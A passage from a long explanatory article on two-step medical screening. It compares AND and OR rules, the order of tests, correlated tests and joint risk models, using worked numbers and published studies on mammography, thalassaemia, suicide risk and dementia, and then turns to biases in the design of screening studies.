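The effects reverse in a rule-in design, which follows the OR rule. Software that sends its positive results straight to follow-up is most useful if it finds cancers that the radiologist would miss and raises the same false alarms as the radiologist.

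Mastrianni and colleagues credit Shen with noting these effects in 2008. Their proof covers several standard copulas, which are ways of linking two score distributions, and extends to any copula in which a single parameter steadily strengthens the link. In three mammography datasets, predictions based on the measured correlations fitted the results better than predictions that assumed independence.

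The theorem compares pairs of tests with the same individual accuracy. It does not show that a rule-out design performs better than the radiologist alone, and it assumes that removing some images does not change how the radiologist scores the rest. It can also be hard to get two tests to agree on diseased images without also agreeing on false positives. Two readers of the same image may agree on an obvious tumour, but the same harmless shadow may also mislead both of them.

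### A second stage that adds false positives

A two-stage pipeline can refer people who test positive at either stage, rather than only those who test positive at both, as under the AND rule. *A dual-modal machine learning framework* (Wijesinghe, Liyanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline, developed in Sri Lanka to find carriers of β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Carriers have no symptoms, but a child who inherits the mutation from both parents can need transfusions for life. A neural network first classifies each person from a routine blood count. If the result is negative, a technician prepares a blood smear, and a second network examines photographs of the cells. Anyone positive at either stage has a laboratory test that measures types of haemoglobin. This test was also the study's reference standard.

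This is an OR rule because the negatives go on to the second network. The test group had 17 carriers and 28 non-carriers. The published percentages also show how the AND rule would have performed with the same two networks.

| | Carriers missed (of 17) | False positives (of 28) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count alone | 2 | 2 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Smear alone | 2 | 10 | 88.2% | 64.3% |
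| OR rule (the pipeline) | 0 | 11 | 100% | 60.7% |
| AND rule | 4 | 1 | 76.5% | 96.4% |

The second stage found the two carriers that the blood count had missed, but false positives rose from 2 to 11. Wijesinghe and colleagues accept the increase because they consider a missed carrier worse than an unnecessary laboratory test. Their pipeline saves some smears, since only 97 of the 152 people in the whole study needed one. But in the test group it would send 28 people to the laboratory, compared with 17 after the blood count alone.

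In mass screening, the smear stage would produce many more false positives for each extra carrier it found. Wijesinghe and colleagues cite carrier rates of 1.0% to 2.1% in Sri Lanka's main ethnic groups. If 2% of 10,000 people were carriers and the error rates stayed the same, adding the smear stage would find about 24 more carriers and produce about 3,150 more false positives. These projections are rough. With only 17 carriers, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 100% starts at 80.5%. The interval for specificity runs from 41% to 79%. Many participants had come to a specialist centre because of suspected anaemia, so false positives might be less common in the general population.

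### Which test goes first

Under the AND and OR rules, reversing the order of the tests does not change the final results if both thresholds stay fixed. Whichever test comes first, the same people are positive on both tests and the same people are positive on at least one. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

With fixed networks and thresholds, the true specificity has to be the same in both orders. The thalassaemia study appears to contradict this, reporting 60.7% with the blood count first and 64.3% with the smear first. But in its step-by-step figures for the smear-first order, the smear network cleared 18 of the 28 non-carriers and the blood-count network then cleared 17 of those 18, so the final specificity was 17 of 28, or 60.7%. The step-by-step figures for the blood-count-first order give 53.6%, so the study's tables are not fully consistent.

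Order does change how many people need the second test. If p is the prevalence, the share of people who need it is

AND rule: p × Se1 + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp1)

OR rule: p × (1 − Se1) + (1 − p) × Sp1

These formulas use the accuracy of the first test but not the second. If the condition is rare and the first test is specific, few people take the second test under the AND rule, while almost everyone does under the OR rule.

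Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, use these shares to calculate the expected cost and harm of each order. Suppose test A has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and test B has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 1% prevalence, an AND programme for 10,000 people needs 2,075 second tests if it starts with A, but only 580 if it starts with B. If the tests are independent, either order finds about 81 cases and produces 99 false positives.

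Starting with B means fewer people need a second test, but all 10,000 have to take B. If A costs 10 pounds and B costs 200, starting with A costs about 515,000 pounds and starting with B about 2 million. Starting with A is cheaper whenever A's price is below about 84% of B's. The same calculation applies to harm, which is why a questionnaire or blood test usually comes before a biopsy.

Order does matter under the third rule, because the first test alone decides the result for everyone outside its unclear range, and swapping the tests would change who those people are. Order can also matter when a person interprets the second test. Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to change their thresholds if software has already removed the images least likely to show cancer.

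### Why the first threshold is low

In an AND programme, a case that the first test misses never reaches the second. The programme's sensitivity is the first test's sensitivity multiplied by the share of the cases it found that the second test also finds.

If the programme has to find 90% of cases and the second test finds 95% of those it receives, the first test needs a sensitivity of about 94.7%. In the two-curve example, this requires a threshold of about 0.38, at which roughly 3,500 of the 9,900 healthy people would need the second test. A low first threshold therefore makes sense only if the second test is safe and affordable enough for that many people and can clear most of them.

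*Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) gives a practical example of this choice. It describes a set of models that marks possible nodules on lung scans so that experts can label them for research. Two models first search each scan. The pipeline accepts spots that both mark, and uses a malignancy score to help decide what to do with spots that only one marks. To choose the threshold for this score, Tushar and Lo compared the scores of 417 cancerous spots and about 1,145 others.

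| Cancerous spots missed (of 417) | Other spots passed on | Share of all spots passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,117 | 98% |
| 5 | 1,048 | 93% |
| 10 | 866 | 82% |
| 20 | 725 | 72% |

They chose the last row, a threshold of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept 397 of the 417 cancerous spots, or 95%, but also kept 63% of the non-cancerous ones. To keep every cancerous spot, they would have had to keep almost all the spots.

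These figures count spots, not patients, and come from the data used to choose the score's threshold. Tri-Reader also has a third step, which keeps any low-scoring spot that the search models marked with enough confidence. A screening programme that sends people home after a negative first test has no such step, so it has more reason to set a low threshold.

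## Two steps compared with one model at the same specificity

Studies of two-step screening often report that false positives fell after the second test. False positives cannot rise under the AND rule, however poor the second test is. Even a coin toss after each positive result would remove about half of the false positives, along with about half of the true positives.

A stricter threshold on the first test also reduces false positives. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* applied a suicide-risk model to a year of mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system. The model produced a median of 162 alerts a day with a threshold at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, 14 at the 99th, and 4 at the 99.5th.

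A two-step design therefore needs to be compared with three alternatives. One is the first test alone at its original threshold, which shows how many false positives the second test removed and how many cases it missed. Another is the first test with its threshold raised until its specificity matches that of the two-step design. If this stricter test finds as many cases, the second test was unnecessary. The last is a joint model, which uses both measurements on everyone.

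### The comparison in numbers

Suppose we add a second test to the two-curve example. Its scores have the same distributions as the first test's, and the two tests' errors are independent. Both tests have a threshold of 1, so each alone has a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. Under the AND rule, the pair has a sensitivity of 71% (0.84 × 0.84) and a false-positive rate of 2.5% (0.16 × 0.16), so its specificity is 97.5%.

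To reach that specificity alone, the first test needs a threshold of 1.96, and its sensitivity falls to Φ(2 − 1.96), or 52%.

The joint model adds the two scores. The sum has a mean of 0 in healthy people and 4 in people with the condition, with a standard deviation of √2 in both groups. The means are therefore 4/√2 = 2.83 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for a single test. At 97.5% specificity, the joint model's sensitivity is Φ(2.83 − 1.96), or 81%.

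| Strategy | Cases found (of 100) | False positives (about) | PPV | People who take the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, threshold 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 5.1% | none |
| First test, threshold 1.96 | 52 | 249 | 17% | none |
| Two-step AND rule | 71 | 249 | 22% | 1,655 |
| Joint model | 81 | 249 | 24% | 10,000 |

The two-step rule finds 19 more cases than the stricter first test with the same number of false positives, so the second test is useful here. The joint model finds another 10, but everyone has to take both tests.

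In the same comparison, a weak second test can do worse than raising the first test's threshold. If the second test's sensitivity and specificity are both 70% and its errors are still independent of the first test's, the two-step rule reduces false positives from 1,571 to about 471 but finds only 59 cases. Raising the first test's threshold to 1.67 gives the same number of false positives and finds 63 cases.

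The AND rule also discards information, because it reduces each score to a yes or a no. The programme could instead add the two scores for the 1,655 people who take the second test and base the final result on the sum. At 97.5% specificity, the programme would then find about 76 cases instead of 71, without testing more people. If it also lowered the first threshold to 0.5, about 3,150 people would take the second test and the programme would find about 80 cases, almost as many as the joint model.

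Lowering the first threshold does not help if the programme keeps the AND rule and the same specificity, because the second threshold would have to rise to 1.39 and the programme would find only 68 cases. *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* defines ROC curves for AND and OR rules. These rules have a separate threshold for each test, so many pairs of thresholds give the same specificity. A fair comparison should use the pair that finds the most cases.

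### Correlated tests

The second test adds less if the two tests tend to err on the same people. The next table varies the correlation between the two tests' scores, which is the same among cases and healthy people. (The tables in the previous section used the correlation between the tests' results, recorded only as positive or negative.) Both tests have the same threshold, which rises with the correlation to keep their combined specificity at 97.5%.

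| Correlation between scores | Stricter first test | Two-step AND rule | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 71% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 65% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two-step rule finds 8 more cases per 100 than the stricter first test, down from 19. The joint model finds 12 more than the stricter first test, down from 29.

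In practice, the gain from adding a second test can be small, as a study of short dementia tests shows. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults*, gave four such tests to 2,015 people aged 65 or over in eastern China, 444 of whom had dementia. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a widely used set of questions, had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 81.4%. Also requiring a positive result on a clock-drawing test lowered sensitivity to 84.9% and raised specificity to 90.4%. False positives fell from about 293 to 150, but they would have fallen to about 53 if the two tests' errors had been independent. Missed cases rose from 32 to 67.

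The study does not give results for a stricter MMSE cut-off. But if MMSE scores were normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without the condition, a cut-off with 90.4% specificity would have a sensitivity of about 85%, the same as the two-step rule. Requiring a positive result on all four tests gave a sensitivity of 76.6% at 94.1% specificity, slightly below the roughly 79% expected from the MMSE alone at that specificity, on the same assumption. Yang and colleagues also concluded that combining the tests did not significantly improve screening, and it took more time.

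### Why no rule can beat the true risk

The joint model's advantage in the example illustrates a general result. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, proved that the best way to combine several markers is the risk score, which is the probability of disease given all the marker values. At any specificity, no other rule based on the same markers, including any AND or OR rule, can find more cases.

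The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing. By this lemma, the most sensitive rule with a given false-positive rate gives a positive result whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. The ratio here is calculated for a set of marker values instead of a positive result. Each set of values that a rule counts as positive adds some cases and some false positives. A programme that must limit false positives therefore finds the most cases by starting with the values that add the most cases per false positive, which are those with the highest ratios.

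A person's odds of disease after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. The odds before the test are the same for everyone tested, so ranking people by risk is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio. The result does not depend on how bad each kind of error is, which matters only when someone chooses a threshold on the curve.

In the two-test example with independent errors, the likelihood ratio is e^(2 × sum of scores − 4). A person who scores 3 on the first test and 0.9 on the second has a 31% risk, but is negative under the AND rule because the second score is below 1. A person who scores 1.1 on both tests is positive under the AND rule, with a risk of 1.5%. At 97.5% specificity, the joint model's threshold is a sum of 2.77, so it classifies the first person as positive and the second as negative.

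The theorem applies to the true risk, which researchers have to estimate. McIntosh and Pepe note that methods such as logistic regression give suitable weights for the markers, at least in large samples. But the model also needs the right form. In *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2017) explain that a weighted sum is the best possible combination if the markers are normally distributed and vary together in the same way in both groups. The two-curve example meets this condition, but real markers may not.

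In one of their simulations, two markers were strongly correlated among people with the disease and uncorrelated among everyone else. At a false-positive rate of 10%, logistic regression trained on 800 people found 32% of cases. The better marker alone would have found about 31%, so combining the markers barely helped. The true risk depends on squares and products of the markers, which the model left out. A rule that classified people as positive only if their markers fell within an ellipse around the typical values for people with the disease would have found nearly 90% of cases.

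A joint model can also miss its intended specificity. Meisner and colleagues used data from 332 women of Pima Indian heritage to predict diabetes, and set thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 10%. In another 200 women from the same study, the false-positive rate was 18% for logistic regression and about 26% for their own method, which they designed to maximise sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate.

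### Reasons to prefer two steps

Cost is the most obvious reason to use two steps even if a joint model would find more cases. If the second test costs 200 pounds, giving it to all 10,000 people in the example instead of 1,655 costs about 1.67 million pounds more and finds ten more cases. Lowering the first threshold to 0.5 and adding the scores finds nine of those ten for about 300,000 pounds more.

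If the second test caused a serious complication in one person in 1,000, using the joint model would lead to about ten complications and using the two-step rule to fewer than two, nearly all of them in healthy people.

Two-step testing also gives most people a faster result. In the example, 83% get a negative result after the first test, whereas nobody gets a result from the joint model until both measurements are ready. But people whose first test is positive may wait longer for a final result, particularly if the second test requires another appointment.

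*An Opportunistic Screening Strategy for Gastric Cancer* directly compares two-step screening protocols with a one-step protocol. In the two-step protocols, people with a high-risk questionnaire score go straight to endoscopy, and people with lower scores go only if a blood test is positive. The one-step protocol gives everyone both the questionnaire and the blood test and uses a combined score. The comparison lets the researchers measure what the extra blood tests in the one-step protocol achieve.

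Missing data are another problem for joint models. If the second measurement is missing, the model has to estimate it or give no result. Training a joint model also requires data from people who have taken both tests, including many whose first result was negative. A programme that has given the second test only to people who tested positive on the first does not have these data.

The difficulty is greatest when the second test was introduced after the model was trained. The programme can apply an AND rule as soon as the new test is available, because the rule needs only a threshold for each test. But the programme won't know how many false positives the rule removes until enough people have taken both tests to measure the dependence between the results. A simple rule can also outperform a joint model that estimates risk badly, as the simulation with the ellipse suggests.

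Sometimes the second test is effectively the reference standard. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*, for example, recommends screening people with a model first, then giving biochemical tests to those it flags. If those tests define who has diabetes, no false positives remain after the second step, however good or bad the model is. The relevant figures are then how many people need the biochemical tests and how many cases the model misses.

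### Cascades that reuse the same measurements

Some two-stage systems apply two models to the same measurements. This does not reduce the number of tests, because everyone has already had every measurement taken. At the same specificity, such a system also cannot have higher sensitivity than a single model that ranks people by their true risk given those measurements, because it only combines the same information in another way. It may still outperform a poorly fitted single model, but a better single model might do so too.

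*A Maturation-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Screening the Nutritional Status of Adolescents* (Ghouili, Farhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of this kind. The researchers used data on 4,232 Tunisian adolescents to train a random forest that classifies them as underweight, normal or overweight. Its ten predictors included body mass, waist circumference, age and sleep. In the test group, the model found 128 of 183 underweight adolescents, a sensitivity of 70%. A two-stage version found about six more, raising sensitivity to 73.2%.

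The paper gives no specificity for the two-stage version, so the improvement may come entirely from a lower cut-off. The first stage had an AUC of 0.911. If its scores followed two normal curves of equal width, lowering specificity by about 1.5 percentage points would raise sensitivity by the same amount.

The researchers also recommend a check by school health staff, who would verify the body mass index (BMI), review growth charts and interview the student. In their example of a school with 1,000 students, the single model flags 98 underweight students and about 95 others. The staff check can remove many of those 95 because it adds new information. But the researchers defined underweight by BMI cut-offs for age and sex, and they weighed and measured every participant. A school with the same data could calculate each student's BMI and would not need the model to find underweight students.

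### A questionnaire and a record-based model for suicide risk

In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) compared a questionnaire, a model based on health records and both ways of combining them. They analysed adult emergency visits between October 2019 and October 2021 at one facility of the Indian Health Service, the US government agency that provides health care to Native Americans. The main analysis covered 26,896 visits by 7,897 patients, nearly all of them American Indian. Of these, 102 visits (0.4%) by 55 patients were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days.

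The questionnaire, Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), has four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and a "yes" to any of them makes the result positive. The model is a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.83. Its predictors include diagnoses, medication, earlier visits, past suicide attempts and earlier screening results. The researchers tested the model with cut-offs at the 95th and 75th percentiles of predicted risk.

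| Strategy | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity | PPV (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ alone | 17.8% (7.3–28.2) | 97.0% | 2.2% (1.0–3.4) |
| Model alone, 95th percentile | 42.9% (28.7–57.2) | 95.5% | 3.5% (2.2–4.8) |
| Model alone, 75th percentile | 78.2% (64.8–91.5) | 75.1% | 1.2% (0.9–1.4) |
| Series (AND), 95th percentile | 12.9% (3.6–22.1) | 99.1% | 5.0% (1.4–8.6) |
| Series (AND), 75th percentile | 16.4% (5.9–26.8) | 98.0% | 2.9% (1.2–4.5) |
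| Parallel (OR), 95th percentile | 47.8% (34.4–61.2) | 93.4% | 2.7% (1.8–3.6) |
| Parallel (OR), 75th percentile | 79.5% (67.1–92.0) | 74.2% | 1.2% (0.9–1.4) |

The series rule at the 95th percentile has the highest PPV, more than twice that of the ASQ alone. It produces 240 false-positive visits, compared with about 1,200 for the model alone at the same cut-off. But it identifies only about 13 of the 102 visits that preceded an attempt or death, while the model alone identifies about 44.

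The study reports no cut-off above the 95th percentile, so the model's sensitivity at a stricter cut-off must be estimated. If the model's scores followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would put the means 1.35 standard deviations apart, and sensitivity at 99.1% specificity would be about 15%. Fitting normal curves to the model's two published operating points instead gives about 21%. Both estimates are higher than the series rule's sensitivity of 12.9%, but they fall within that figure's confidence interval.

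Such estimates are unreliable at very high specificity. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* describes a model that predicts suicidal behaviour in people with multiple sclerosis, with an AUC of 0.77. Under the equal-width assumption, the model's sensitivity at 99% specificity would be about 10%, but it detected only 1 of 52 cases, or 2%. The American Indian model's sensitivity could also be lower than estimated, so the comparison at 99.1% specificity remains unresolved.

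The series rule at the 75th percentile has a sensitivity of 16.4% at 98.0% specificity, and it can be compared with the single model without any assumption about the curves. If the clinic kept a random 44% of the visits that the model flags at the 95th percentile, the false-positive rate would fall from 4.5% to 2.0%, and sensitivity from 42.9% to 19.1%. Random selection would therefore do slightly better than the series rule, and selecting the visits with the highest predicted risk should do better still. With only 102 positive visits, the difference could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the series rule beats the model with a stricter threshold.

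The parallel rule does no better by this standard. At the 95th percentile, its sensitivity is 47.8% and its specificity is 93.4%. Slightly lowering the model's own cut-off would give a sensitivity of about 47% to 50% at the same specificity.

The ASQ probably adds little partly because the model already uses earlier screening results. Among visits not followed by an attempt or death, about 0.9% were positive on both tests, compared with the 0.14% expected if the errors were independent. The study may also understate the ASQ's accuracy. Behavioural health staff further assessed patients who screened positive, and if this prevented some attempts, the study counted those correct warnings as false positives. However, none of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in the previous 90 days. Researchers have never validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations.

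Goklish and colleagues did not build a joint model that included the patient's current answers. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, using 120,398 adult patient encounters. They combined risk predictions from another questionnaire, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, with those from a record-based model. The combination predicted suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts better than either source alone, so a questionnaire can add information when it is combined with a record-based model.

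Two other studies compared questionnaires with models at a matched operating point. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,653 young people in emergency care. According to Goklish and colleagues, when the algorithm and screening flagged the same share of patients, the algorithm identified 51% of later suicide attempts and screening identified 37%.

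An earlier study at an Indian Health Service unit in the Southwest had a different result. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested models from other health systems on 331,588 visits. They compared the models with an OR rule that flagged anyone with a recent positive questionnaire, a recent diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or any past attempt. For attempts within 90 days, the better model had an AUC of 0.81 and the OR rule 0.66. But at 35% sensitivity, staff would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits per true case with the model (95% confidence interval 28 to 74) and 39 with the OR rule (30 to 52). The model could also reach 70% sensitivity, which the OR rule could not, but staff would then have had to evaluate 123 flagged visits per true case.

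The series rule also has practical drawbacks. Goklish and colleagues consider it infeasible where hospitals already screen everyone, and ethically problematic because patients the model rated as low risk would not be asked about suicidal thoughts. With the cut-off at the 75th percentile, only about a quarter of visits would involve the questionnaire, but this would save little time per skipped visit because the questionnaire has only four questions.

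The researchers prefer the parallel rule as a safety net. The best argument for it is that each test can cover patients for whom the other lacks data. Of all 42,915 emergency visits in the period, 37% had no documented ASQ result, and the model could assess many of those patients from their records. The questionnaire covers patients new to the health system, about whom the model has little information. At the 95th percentile, staff would have to follow up about 37 flagged visits for each one that preceded an attempt or death.

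## How studies of two-step screening are designed and where they go wrong

In their suicide-risk study, Goklish and colleagues used existing questionnaire answers and health records to calculate what each rule would have done, without running a two-step programme. Some studies use a weaker design and only multiply the accuracy figures that other researchers published for each test. Others use a stronger one and randomise people to different pathways. The stronger designs need more people and more time.

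### Multiplying published accuracies

The cheapest design recruits no patients and combines published results. If two papers each report 90% sensitivity for a different test, multiplying the figures gives 81% sensitivity for the AND rule, which counts a person as positive only if both tests are positive. This is correct only if the tests err independently and both papers studied the kind of people the programme will screen.

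*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* shows how wrong it can be to assume that two tests are independent. It pools 11 studies of two ultrasound markers for Down syndrome, a short thigh bone (femur) and a short upper arm bone (humerus) in the fetus. One study had 400 unaffected fetuses. Of the 40 with a short femur, 19 also had a short humerus (odds of 19 to 21), compared with only 6 of the other 360 (odds of 6 to 354). The odds ratio, which is the first odds divided by the second, is 53, but it would be 1 if the tests were independent.

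Across all the studies, the odds ratio was about 22 in unaffected fetuses and 61 in affected ones.

| | Assuming independence | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, sensitivity | 12.3% | 28.3% |
| AND rule, specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| OR rule, sensitivity | 58.2% | 40.7% |
| OR rule, specificity | 88.0% | 90.3% |

In 10,000 unaffected pregnancies, the AND rule would produce about 260 false positives, compared with 40 if the markers were independent. The data come from the 1990s, so they illustrate the error but don't show how current antenatal screening performs.

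Independence is sometimes a reasonable approximation. The same researchers analysed a symptom score and a rapid antigen test for streptococcal throat infection, and the odds ratios were only 3.2 and 1.5. Allowing for dependence changed the AND rule's sensitivity from 65.9% to 65.2% and its specificity from 98.3% to 97.6%. The weaker dependence is plausible because symptoms and a throat swab measure different things, whereas the two bones grow together. But only five of the 11 ultrasound studies published the full table of joint results, which is needed to measure the dependence.

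### Stored data and paired studies

A retrospective simulation applies the screening rules to stored results. It can include many thousands of people and try any pair of thresholds, and it can directly measure the dependence between the two tests if the same people have both results. But people who have both results may be unusual. In the Oxford data on repeat stool tests, for example, the samples came from routine requests by general practitioners, who may have had a particular reason to repeat a test.

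Stored data also can't show how people would have behaved. A radiologist who read a mammogram years ago might have read it differently had they known that software would flag it. Thresholds can go out of date too, as Google's did in London.

In a paired study, everyone has both tests and the reference standard, so researchers can calculate the results of any rule for using the tests, including the first test alone with a stricter threshold. Whoever interprets one test should not know the result of the other. QUADAS-C, a tool for judging the risk of bias in comparisons of tests, includes questions about this blinding and about whether the study used a paired or randomised design, according to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026).

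The main drawback is cost, because at 1% prevalence a study needs about 10,000 people to include 100 cases, and all 10,000 need three procedures. Researchers often save money by skipping some procedures for some people. In one of the streptococcus studies, everyone had the antigen test and a throat culture, but only people positive on at least one of them received a symptom score. The score's false-positive rate was therefore based only on uninfected people with a false positive on the antigen test. If the score and the antigen test are dependent, this rate does not apply to uninfected people in general.

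### Prospective use and randomised trials

A prospective single-arm study puts new patients through the pathway and measures attendance, workload and how many referrals are correct. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, discuss such a trial by Lehman and colleagues. It gave an MRI scan to 969 women who had cancer in one breast and a normal mammogram of the other. MRI found cancer in the other breast in 3.1% of them. Its sensitivity was 91%, but only for cancers that mammography had missed. The trial had no comparison group, so it also could not show whether the extra scan helped the women live longer.

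A randomised trial assigns people to whole screening pathways by chance, as in MASAI, a Swedish trial of software in mammography screening. The groups are otherwise similar, so researchers can attribute differences in referrals, cancers found and, with enough follow-up, deaths to the pathway. However, a trial tests only the thresholds it uses, and the technology may change before the trial ends.

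Such trials are still scarce for many tests. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* (Shinkins, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examined 22 British assessments of medical tests. Fifteen reported data on patient outcomes, but only three had enough of these data for a meta-analysis.

### Non-inferiority margins

Adding a second test under the AND rule can only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, so researchers have to decide how large a loss is acceptable. They should set this limit, called the non-inferiority margin, before they see the results. They conclude that the two-step pathway is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin.

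Suppose the first test finds 90 of 100 cases and the second test wrongly clears 4 of those 90. Sensitivity falls by 4 percentage points, from 90% to 86%, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss of about 0.2 to 7.8 points. The two-step pathway is non-inferior with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. If the loss stayed at 4 points, the study would need about 1,500 cases to bring the upper limit below 5, which means screening about 150,000 people at 1% prevalence.

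A randomised trial needs even more people, because different people go through each pathway. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people have a missed cancer that appears before the next screening, and the margin is a 20% relative increase. Even if both groups had the same number of missed cancers, each would need about 115,000 people to rule out an increase of that size.

A small study that finds "no significant difference" in sensitivity has not shown non-inferiority. In the Oxford data, the first stool test found nine of the ten cancers, and the second test missed one of those nine. That loss of sensitivity is not statistically significant, but ten cancers are far too few to rule out a serious loss.

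### When only positives get the reference standard

Screening programmes do not usually biopsy people with normal results, so a missed case counts as healthy unless it is found later. This verification bias makes sensitivity look too high.

The two independent tests from earlier, each with 90% sensitivity, find 81 of 100 cases under the AND rule. If only people positive on both tests have a biopsy, and a tenth of the 19 missed cases are found during follow-up, researchers will know of about 83 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 98%.

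The general formula for a single test, where e is the share of missed cases that come to light, is

observed sensitivity = sensitivity / [sensitivity + e × (1 − sensitivity)]

Ringham and colleagues applied this reasoning to MRI after a normal mammogram. They assumed that mammography misses 31% of cancers, MRI misses 14%, and both miss 9%. If a tenth of the cancers that both tests missed were later diagnosed, a study would report a sensitivity of 96% for MRI, which they describe as 12% above its true sensitivity of 86%. But the relevant figure for a woman with a normal mammogram is the share of cancers missed by mammography that MRI finds. Under their assumptions, that share is 22 of every 31, or 71%, so the study would overstate it by 25 percentage points.

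Longer follow-up reduces the bias. In a mammography trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers. The researchers found these only because they had planned a further follow-up period. Without it, they would have overestimated every sensitivity in the trial by about a third. But longer follow-up also counts some cancers that developed after the test.

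Another remedy is to give the reference standard to a random sample of people who tested negative. This gives an unbiased estimate of sensitivity, but an imprecise one when the condition is rare. In the first two-by-two table, 8,920 people tested negative and 10 of them had the condition. A random sample of 500 would probably include one of these cases or none. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the sample included none. If it included one, that case would represent about 18 among everyone who tested negative, and the estimate would fall to 83%.

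A cheaper way to measure the effect of adding a second test is to give both that test and the reference standard to everyone who is positive on the first test. Researchers can then see what share of the first test's true positives, and what share of its false positives, the second test removes. This works no matter how many cases the first test missed.

### Imperfect reference standards

The reference standard may be wrong even when every participant receives it. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, and researchers use it to evaluate a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Among 10,000 people with 100 cases, the reference standard is positive for 90 people with the condition and 99 without it. If the two tests' errors are independent, the test being evaluated is positive for 81 of those 90 and about 10 of those 99. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore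 91/189, or 48%, while its apparent specificity is still about 90%.

The bias can reverse when the second test and the reference standard make the same errors, which can happen if they measure nearly the same thing. If the second test also flags all 99 healthy people whom the reference standard wrongly flags, its apparent sensitivity is 180/189, or 95%.

Some researchers use discrepant analysis, in which a third test settles only the cases where the test and the reference standard disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that it is biased but finds it is sometimes the best of the simple methods. In the example with independent errors, a perfect third test would bring the apparent sensitivity to 92%, close to the true 90%. In the example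 with shared errors, the apparent sensitivity would stay at about 95%, because nobody rechecks the results on which both tests agree.

Statistical models can also allow for errors in the reference standard, but their results depend on assumptions about how large those errors are. Fanshawe and colleagues fitted such a model to the Oxford data and estimated the stool test's sensitivity at 82% (95% interval 57% to 96%), whereas the first test alone had found 90% of the recorded cancers. Allowing for errors in the reference standard explains at most part of this drop, because the model also assumed that both rounds of testing had the same sensitivity, and the second round found only 80%.

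### Case-control samples and tuned thresholds

A case-control study compares people known to have the condition with people known not to have it, often healthy volunteers. This design can overstate the accuracy of a single test, as with the pancreatic cancer test described earlier, and the error can be much larger for two tests.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 people without cancer are healthy and 1,000 have another illness that can cause false positives. Two tests each have a false-positive rate of 3% in the healthy group and 40% in the group with the other illness, and their errors are independent within each group. A study of healthy volunteers would predict that 9 in every 10,000 people without cancer test falsely positive on both tests. The actual number would be about 168, of whom 160 would have the other illness. The tests' errors would be independent among the volunteers but not in the full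 population, because the dependence comes from combining two groups with different false-positive rates.

Tuning thresholds on the evaluation data can also make screening look more accurate than it is, and a two-step design has two thresholds to tune. Suppose researchers set the second threshold at the lowest score of any case in their study, so the second step appears to miss no cases. With 20 cases, on average 1 in 21 future cases will score below that threshold, so the step's expected sensitivity is about 95%, not 100%. With 10 cases, it is about 91%. These figures hold for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as future cases resemble those in the study.

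### What accuracy studies leave out

Some people never return for the second test. In the example with two 90% tests, 1,080 people need it. If a fifth of them do not attend, the programme finds about 65 cases instead of 81. Dropout also reduces false positives from 99 to 79, which slightly improves specificity. A study that analyses only people who completed both steps would miss the lost cases.

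The two-by-two table also omits delay. A cancer counts as found whether the second test is done the same day or three months later, although the cancer may have grown in the meantime.

False positives also add up over repeated screenings. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* (2016), the estimated risk of at least one false positive after ten mammography screenings was 17% for women who reported no symptoms at screening and 38% for those who reported symptoms. False positives can be more common at the first visit. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* (2025) uses rates of 4.5% at the first screening and 2.5% at later ones in Norway. From the Norwegian screening programme's data, it estimates 14,700 false positives per 100,000 women between ages 50 and 69.

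People may also be screened for several diseases. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) combined 116 studies to estimate the chance that Americans who follow national screening guidelines for 11 diseases will get at least one false positive.

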